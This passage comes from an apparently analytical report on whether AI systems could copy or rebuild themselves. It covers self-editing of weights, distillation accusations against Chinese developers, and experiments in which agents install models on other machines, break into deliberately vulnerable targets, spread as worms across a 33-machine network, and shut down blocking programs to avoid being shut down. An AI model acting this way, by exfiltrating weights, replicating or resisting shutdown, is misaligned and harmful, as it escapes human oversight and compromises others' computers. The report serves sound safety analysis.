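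That is roughly 130,000 numbers, or about 260 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An edit this small seems unlikely to contain much mathematics, and it probably helped the model make better use of what it had already learned. If so, it is a form of the elicitation that may explain the results of s1, but one that takes fewer resources.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without training and gained 6.6 percentage points. It also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, which recovered over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models failed. The method might help an AI whose copied file had been corrupted, but only if most of the weights were already there.

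Agents also change as they accumulate notes and tools, even when their weights stay the same. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report puts this under "uncontrolled AI R&D", which could be misread as models training other models. Liu and colleagues studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent stores unsafe shortcuts in its memory, or creates harmful tools and keeps using them. The problem persisted at levels they considered non-negligible, and safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. They also observed agents on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, and found that participating did not necessarily make them less safe.

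These results matter most for substitution, because the new model could inherit the first agent's bad habits without any of its training.

### Pretraining a new model

Every agent on PostTrainBench started with a finished base model. Producing a base model, called pretraining, is a different job, and a mistake in it may show up only after hundreds of chips have run for days.

The evidence here comes from agents working on small models whose training people had already set up. One benchmark tests whether agents can match how much people have sped up the training of GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered 46% of the human speed-up with hints.

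doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which an agent inspects a network during training, identifies what it is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the training objective or the network's design. The agent also builds the tools it needs for this. The company tried it on nanochat, a small language model project, which is a much smaller task than training a large base model.

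Agents have fine-tuned existing models from start to finish, with uneven results. In the pretraining experiments, they improved parts of small runs. Neither experiment had an agent gather trillions of tokens, obtain the chips and produce a large base model by itself.

### Forecasts that a model will train its successor

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a person could then tell the system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do the whole job on its own. He expects the current trend to accelerate. Axios notes that the warning also suits Anthropic, which has built its brand on being the responsible developer.

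Clark had written about the PostTrainBench results in *ImportAI 449*, which describes humans as "still much better" at the task, so the forecast depends on how fast agents are improving. The benchmark supports that part of the argument, since scores more than doubled in six months. But they rose from a very low base, and the early points were the easiest to gain.

Rank and colleagues report that Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that it sped up some tasks but did not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. They consider newer models much stronger because these can choose data, manage experiments and write whole training programs on their own.

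*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of research on systems that improve themselves, finds that these systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies it covers don't yet establish that this improvement reliably accelerates. A forecast like Clark's could come true without acceleration, since training one successor would be enough.

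Even if Clark is right, the successor would be trained inside a company, with the company's chips, data and records of past experiments. A model that could do this would have the skill to retrain itself from scratch, but outside the company it would still have to find the computing power. Fine-tuning a downloaded model, however, takes so little computing power that the agent's skill is already the main limit.

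## What distillation between companies shows

American AI companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of collecting the outputs of closed American models and training their own models on them. If the accusations are true, these are the largest real attempts to rebuild a model's abilities from its outputs. They also suggest a rough upper limit on what an AI could do alone, since it would have fewer chips, less money and no staff. The limit is only rough because the developers wanted a good product, which isn't quite the same as a copy of the original model.

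### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Acting as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
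| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The developers wanted good answers to train on directly and large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's requests were the most varied. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Laboratory work suggests that explanations written after the fact help a student model. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. An archive of old outputs couldn't provide these grades, because the grader has to evaluate each new attempt.

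Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified all three developers with high confidence, from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post describes this evidence but does not include it.

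OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. It also said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through disguised third-party routes. Mahmood, in testimony to the same committee, cited OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies had built "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for the purpose. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data from OpenAI's interface as early as 2024.

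In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the complaint, saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that Moonshot built an internal platform for this that could switch quickly between methods of access.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of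 $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data. That objection has some merit, since a teacher model's outputs can cost far more than training on them.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists a dozen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. By Epoch AI's release dates, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, all after that period. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the original R1 can't have been trained on their outputs. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating throughout 2025.

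### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations five days after Kratsios' post. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, apparently to suggest that there isn't time to copy them. But if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, a company can start collecting a new model's outputs within a day.

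Chinese officials were less categorical in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

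Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These are in one respect better evidence than the accusations, because Chinese researchers and companies wrote many of them about their own work. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that the practice is real and fairly open, but they aren't enough to establish whether it happened on the scale that Anthropic and the agencies describe.

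The models' writing also provides some evidence. Epoch AI mentions analyses comparing which words and phrases different models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### How much the outputs were worth

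Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated the size of each campaign in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic counted exchanges, so the number of tokens depends on how long they were. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each:

16.4 million × (10,000 to 25,000) ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens.

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion tokens and thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Olmo 3's set of example answers had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that amount very reasonable.

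DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, on the other hand, would have had a negligible effect on its next model, according to Lambert. At the same length per exchange, they come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4.3 billion tokens of R1's answers that made Qwen2.5-32B so much better at mathematics. But DeepSeek's models already reasoned well, so training on a few billion more tokens would have helped them less. An AI that started from one of today's best open-weight models would be in much the same position, and might need a great deal of text to improve it noticeably.

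Training on even the largest of these sets takes little compute. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, one pass through 400 billion tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP,

which is under 3% of the compute that trained K2. Buying the text is the larger expense. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, 150 to 400 billion output tokens would cost $6 million to $16 million. The companies used earlier models and probably paid less, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

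Lambert points out that the number of tokens is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, so working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Lambert doesn't think distillation from Claude is a crucial factor in these companies' post-training.

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked more generally whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Some Chinese developers are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined.

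The evidence Epoch AI found is patchy. Models distilled from R1 reached a given score on GPQA with several times less general-training compute than ordinary models, and a given score on MATH with at least hundreds of times less. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to overall ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

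One of these cases is measured in tokens and another in parameters, and neither unit converts neatly into FLOP. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold reduction, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would do about as well as one with 40% and no distillation. The reduction can be much larger for a few narrow skills.

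Companies that copy others' methods still need to do their own research. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### Distillation as a head start

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people have oversold distillation. In Millidge's account, a teacher's reasoning mostly gives the student a "cold start", meaning enough skill to solve hard problems some of the time. The big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, where a teacher's outputs don't help and can even do harm.

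Millidge argues that a company could also get the cold start without a teacher, by having its model try each problem many times and training it on the best attempts. This works but takes more compute. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model using only reinforcement learning, and it learned to reason, though less efficiently. The LessWrong discussion *do your capabilities homework* gives a more recent example in MAI-Thinking-1, a model near the frontier that Microsoft trained without distillation. Millidge is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its training text, because the internet is now full of such reasoning.

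Lambert partly agrees. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's attempts, and a company can't substitute another model's text for those. This fits the laboratory results, where a base model trained with a good enough reinforcement learning method outperformed the student that R1 had taught.

But a head start can still save a lot of money. Millidge says that Zyphra distils because it is vastly cheaper than paying experts to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's figure of a several-fold saving is therefore compatible with Millidge's claim that Chinese companies could manage without distillation. Very roughly, a threefold saving is worth about six months of waiting for methods to improve if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, or a full year if it falls threefold. On those figures, losing access to the outputs of American models would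 slow the Chinese developers noticeably without stopping them. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a delay.

### The lag behind closed models

The time followers take to catch up is the most direct measure of how close they get. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

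Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models.

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two lags overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights.

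Later measurements found similar gaps. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models match the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and it is still somewhat longer on extended tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

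Kimi K3 seemed to close most of that distance in July. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts it within three points of Fable 5. But Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Moonshot conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

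It would be a mistake to credit distillation with the whole of this performance. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a useful example because Epoch AI has estimates of its training compute. It scores 148 on the index, and GPT-5, released a little under six months earlier, scores 150, which is within the margin of error. The ratio of their training compute is

(6.6 × 10²⁵) / (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 11.

If methods improve tenfold a year, ordinary progress between the two releases explains a factor of about 3 and leaves a factor of nearly 4 unexplained. If they improve threefold a year, the unexplained factor is about 7. Distillation could account for either remainder if it gives the several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates. The remainder could also come from good engineering at Moonshot, training aimed at benchmarks, or an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The yearly rates partly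 reflect distillation too, so the calculation may count some of its effect twice.

The history of the lag doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. Epoch AI had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag therefore grew slightly while the alleged campaigns were at their largest, but it might have grown more without distillation.

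Even the teacher's identity is becoming harder to establish. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* observes that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are, in turn, building products on Chinese open models.

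### How an AI on its own would differ

The developers behind all of these campaigns wanted Claude's skills and had no reason to preserve its character. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write answers that would steer its own models away from topics China censors. Anthropic expects that models distilled this way won't keep the original's safeguards. The accusers don't claim that even the skills were fully copied. Kratsios says in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) that distillers can't replicate an American model's full capabilities and instead make similar models to sell more cheaply.

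Unlike these companies, an AI with its own archive wouldn't have to buy the outputs, and the archive might include the full reasoning that Moonshot and DeepSeek had to ask Claude to reconstruct. In most other respects, the AI would be worse off than the companies.

The most obvious thing an AI would lack is chips. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so training all of it at 16 bytes per weight takes about 16,600 gigabytes of memory, or 208 H100s. One pass through 400 billion tokens would take about 11 days on those chips and cost $180,000 in rent. An AI could use far fewer chips by training a smaller model or only a small addition to the weights, but it would still need some for reinforcement learning. The companies themselves seem to have wanted more chips than they had. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) reports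 that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around export controls.

The companies also have staff who know how to use the material. AsiaOne reports that Chinese firms write software to automate distillation and that specialist workers prepare the training data. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, and an agent's labour costs much less. But in March 2026 agents were still far worse at post-training than the developers. They have improved since then, and their lack of skill is probably the disadvantage that will shrink fastest.

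An AI acting alone could hardly afford to train its own base model, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did, but it could start from one of the models that all three have published for anyone to download. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, that model has some of Fable's abilities. A Fable agent cut off from its own weights could recover those abilities without any training by moving its notes and tools to K3.

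Companies also have more money and time than the AI would. They can spend millions of dollars on a teacher's outputs, abandon a training run that goes wrong, and try again with the next model. An AI renting chips with whatever it could earn would have fewer attempts. It could instead wait for a free model that matched its old benchmark scores, which would take about four to seven months if the recent lags continue. The wait would be longer for abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

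## Tests in which models are told to copy themselves

An AI that copied its own weights would keep everything a distilled student loses, and it wouldn't have to wait for a free model to catch up. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI agents can make a working copy when told to. The tests vary greatly in difficulty. In some, the agent already has access to the new machine, while in others it has to break in. Some researchers count a copy only if it can run by itself, and others accept one that depends on a model running elsewhere.

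Earlier tests had split the job into parts. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models of the time and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. The models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but had more trouble setting up copies and keeping them running.

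A model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but passing all of them doesn't prove that it can. Small errors add up over a long job. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time will complete all twenty only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes. Researchers have to test the whole job at once to find out whether it can do that.

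### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test run at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers combined each of 32 open-weight models with the same agent harness and told the resulting system to copy itself onto a second machine. The models had between 1.67 billion and 123 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained two of them on the outputs of its R1 model.

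The agent had to log in to the target machine, move the harness and weights to it, install the software the model needed, and start the model and the harness. The researchers had put only basic software on the target, so the agent had to work out what was missing. They gave it no procedure to follow and didn't step in. A trial succeeded if, at the end, the model and the harness were both running on the target and answering requests. Under the paper's definition, a copy must also have the same functions as the original and keep working if the original stops.

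Eleven of the 32 systems made a working copy. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in one trial out of ten. At 123 billion parameters, the rate was seven out of ten. No model that scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded.

Ten trials per system are too few to rule out a low success rate. A system that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves.

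The result was surprising because these models ranked well below the leading closed models of the time. In tests published between April 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found that their models could complete only a few of the main subtasks. Pan and colleagues point out that neither company released enough detail about its harness for others to repeat the tests. The harness Pan and colleagues used prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to write down what it had learned and what was still missing. This design is fairly ordinary, but it may have helped. The companies also set different tasks from those Pan and colleagues used, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

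The main objection to the Fudan test is that copying files is easy for an agent that already has them. The agents mostly typed commands to move files, start programs and check for errors, which system administrators do every day. Pan and colleagues reply that self-replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the agent also has to get the copy running as a service that accepts new instructions. This is a fair description of the work, and two thirds of the systems failed at it. But the researchers had already supplied the weights and a computer able to run them, which would be the hardest things for an escaped AI to get. Both machines were also virtual machines on a physical server, so moving a large file between them was probably quick.

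The result also matters because the task is easy. If a model from 2024 could copy itself on a personal computer, most capable open-weight agents today can presumably do so too, given access to a suitable machine. A copy that includes the harness could then repeat the process.

Pan and colleagues also tried harder conditions. In one set of trials, the target machine lacked some of the necessary software, had a restricted network connection or was short of disk space. In another, they told the system to avoid being shut down. They report successes in both sets, and some agents shut down other programs that were blocking them. These examples show that the agents could sometimes adapt, but not how often they succeeded.

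The study left out closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copied harness would still have called the model on OpenAI's servers and so would not have counted as a separate copy.

### Copying after breaking in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave their agents no login to the target machine, so the agents had to break in before they could install anything. As in the Fudan test, a run succeeded only if a complete copy was answering requests on the new machine. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

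| Model that did the work | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6% to 19% |

Progress had been fast. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded only about 5% of the time. Size mattered less than in the Fudan test, since Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single A100, beat a model over four times as large from the previous Qwen generation and matched GPT-5.4.

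In the runs behind the 81% figure, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, which has none of Opus's training, because Opus can't access its own weights. The Claude and GPT runs therefore show a model installing a different model, and only the Qwen runs show self-replication.

The distinction matters most after the first copy. Suppose that Opus installs Qwen3.6-27B, and that every copy gets one attempt at the next machine. Opus makes the first copy 81% of the time, but Qwen has to make the second and succeeds 33% of the time. The chance of getting two copies in a row is then

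0.81 × 0.33 ≈ 27%.

If Opus could install itself, the success rate would be about 66% (0.81 × 0.81). In practice, a failed copy could try again, but each attempt would still depend on Qwen's skill.

Air and colleagues showed that a successful copy could attack another target and make a further copy. One chain passed through machines in several countries. However, the researchers had prepared the targets, and Live Science describes the systems in the study as intentionally vulnerable.

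The agents had other help. Live in the Future notes that the researchers told them to replicate, gave them a command line and let their commands run without human approval. Every target had a GPU able to run the model and a security flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a machine with both. Many computers have security flaws, but far fewer also have a data-centre GPU.

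Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports that the study is said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI. This is true only of self-replication combined with hacking, because more than a year earlier the Fudan systems had made working copies of themselves on machines they could already use. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI getting out of control by itself. The experiment fits that concern because a person told the agents what to do.

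### A week on a network of 33 machines

Each Palisade run tested a fairly short sequence. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent spread for seven days without human help. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, around an open-weight language model that fits on one GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines representing Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They had planted common security flaws in every machine.

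Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times on a network of 33 machines. On average, the worm found 31.3 flaws, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. They also report that the worm successfully attacked 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws found.

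The 61.8% includes machines whether or not they held the model's weights. The worm installed the language model on computers with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent prompts to a model running on one of the captured GPUs. Those copies would fail the Fudan definition, because they can't keep working without a model on another machine. But the worm as a whole needed no outside service, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

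Clark breaks the result down by step in his newsletter. The worm succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a flaw, 53% at using it, and 88% at copying itself afterwards. A full attack therefore worked about 37% of the time:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37.

This is compatible with the worm reaching 62% of the machines, because it had a week to retry. If attempts were independent, two would give a 60% chance of success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that makes a mistake about a machine may well repeat it.

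The researchers' harness helped the worm a great deal. Small models forget earlier discoveries, repeat failed attempts and write code with errors. The harness compensated by storing what the agent had learned and supplying technical information when needed. Clark notes that the worm also had ready-made tools for the copying step. The 88% therefore partly reflects the researchers' engineering. The Fudan agents, by contrast, had to work out the copying step for themselves.

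Guan and colleagues argue that small models can already reason well enough for this kind of work and mainly lack knowledge, which a harness can provide. Their results support this claim for a network with known types of flaw. They also tested three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and the worm exploited all three. But the experiment doesn't show that the same model could have built the harness. An agent without a harness would have to get one from a person or a more capable model.

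Once the harness exists, copying it along with the weights adds almost nothing to the amount of data. The researchers have withheld key parts of the harness to prevent misuse and plan to let vetted researchers request access. They also chose not to give the worm a way to hide its activity, which left it less capable than it could have been.

### Copying without a data-centre GPU

The Palisade agents and the worm both needed captured GPUs to run a model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team asked whether cheap household devices could run one instead. They report several experiments, each testing a different part of the problem.

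One experiment tested whether everyday devices could run a fairly large model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, small devices for streaming video, at about $55 each. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which takes up 13 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The researchers therefore split the model across the boxes, and each box did the calculations for its part before passing the result on.

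The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand-token reply takes about 43 minutes. An agent that needed 100 steps of 200 tokens each would spend 14 hours writing them, not counting the time to read the results. The 15 boxes cost only about $825 in total, but a task that takes minutes on a server could take most of a day on them. The researchers set up the boxes by hand, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), and no AI copied anything in this experiment.

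A second experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. According to Wallstreetcn, these included a small Nvidia board, a Mac and a computer with a gaming graphics card. Success meant that the installed model loaded and produced output. Because the agent installed a different model, this experiment also tested installation skill rather than self-replication.

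When an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the previous agent's notes and error messages. This raised the success rate from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Giving the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't help, because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions. For a model this limited, an earlier agent's notes can therefore help more than access to a much stronger model.

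The third experiment came closest to self-replication. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. With Z.AI's GLM-5.2 making the decisions, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

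Here again, the model that spread was not the one directing the worm. Wallstreetcn reports that the worm installed Llama-3.1-8B on each machine, not GLM-5.2. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, presumably couldn't have continued the spread by itself, since much newer small models failed the same test. The later generations therefore probably still relied on GLM-5.2 running elsewhere. If so, switching off GLM-5.2 would have stopped the worm from spreading further, although the installed copies of Llama could have kept running.

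The model may also have been easier to run on the cloud computers than it would be on real TV boxes. At 4 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory one of the boxes has, and the box needs some of that for its own software.

In an informal test, the independent writer Saxton (2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote 13 tokens a second, over thirty times as fast as the linked TV boxes, and the computer carried on with its normal work. But the model passed only six of eight simple checks. When Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, it still produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A 4-billion-parameter version might have done better, but it needed 3.6 gigabytes of memory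 and only 3 were free. Models with about 1 billion parameters fit easily on cheap devices but aren't yet reliable enough to do much there.

### The forecast for small models and the objections to it

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on their test by the end of 2026, if such models keep improving at the historical rate. They write that "small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after". Such a program would carry its own model with it and would not need a larger one elsewhere.

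The prediction about matching GLM-5.2 is plausible, since small models have improved quickly and the date was less than three months away when the report came out. But matching GLM-5.2 would not be enough for a model to replicate itself on TV boxes. At 4 bits per weight, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, so it would have to spread itself across several boxes and keep them working together, which people did in the experiment. It would also have to plan its next attack at a fraction of a token per second, or find better hardware.

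Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the claim outright. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". He concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

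Kurtzer's point about instructions applies to every test of this kind. It would be a good objection to a claim that models want to spread, but it is irrelevant to whether they can. His point about the launching software is stronger, because starting the next copy is part of self-replication, and a worm outside the laboratory would have to do it without help.

The researchers largely accept the objection about access. According to Saxton, they say their results are an upper bound because the machines were left open, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that calls the finding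 "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties the experiment revealed.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to read the title, which says that models "may be capable" of self-replicating without a data centre. In the experiments, Gemma ran on the cheap machines but didn't spread, while GLM-5.2 directed the spread but wasn't the model that the worm installed. It's reasonable to expect that one small model will eventually do both, but the experiments don't show this.

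The missing password matters less when the tests are taken together, because the Palisade agents and the Guan worm had to break into their targets. Both often succeeded with models that run on one GPU. But their targets had planted flaws, so the tests provide little evidence about well-maintained machines. The evidence is strongest for neglected machines with a good GPU.

### Closed models and their own weights

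In every test where a model made a copy of itself, its weights were already public. The Fudan researchers chose open-weight models for that reason, and Guan and colleagues needed a model that could run without a company's servers. Palisade tested closed models but gave them Qwen's weights to install. Earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind could in principle have used the companies' own weights, but they included tasks such as installing an open-weight model, according to Pan and colleagues.

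RepliBench comes closest to testing whether a model can copy its own weights, since one of its four areas is weight exfiltration. But AISI designed the suite to test skills separately and simulated outside services where it could. A model that passed the exfiltration tasks would have shown a useful skill without accessing its own weights. Only a developer could set up a full test, because nobody else has the model's weights.

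Such a test would have to start with the agent on one machine and its weights on another, behind the developer's real defences or a close imitation of them. None of the tests described here required the agent to get past such defences to reach its weights. Breaking into a server with a planted flaw is much easier than breaking into the part of a leading AI company's network that holds its model weights.

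The later steps would also be harder. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,500 gigabytes, 46 times as much as Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five and a half hours. Running it would take at least 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, linked closely enough to work as one system, while the Palisade agents needed only one or two GPUs for each copy. Renting the 32 chips would cost about $108 an hour at the price used earlier.

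Opus 4.6 set up Qwen in most of its attempts, so an agent as capable could probably do much of the installation if someone gave it the weights file and the chips. The software that runs a closed model may be private, though, so the agent might have to copy that as well or write a replacement. No test has shown a closed model obtaining its own weights and running them.

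## Whether models copy themselves unasked

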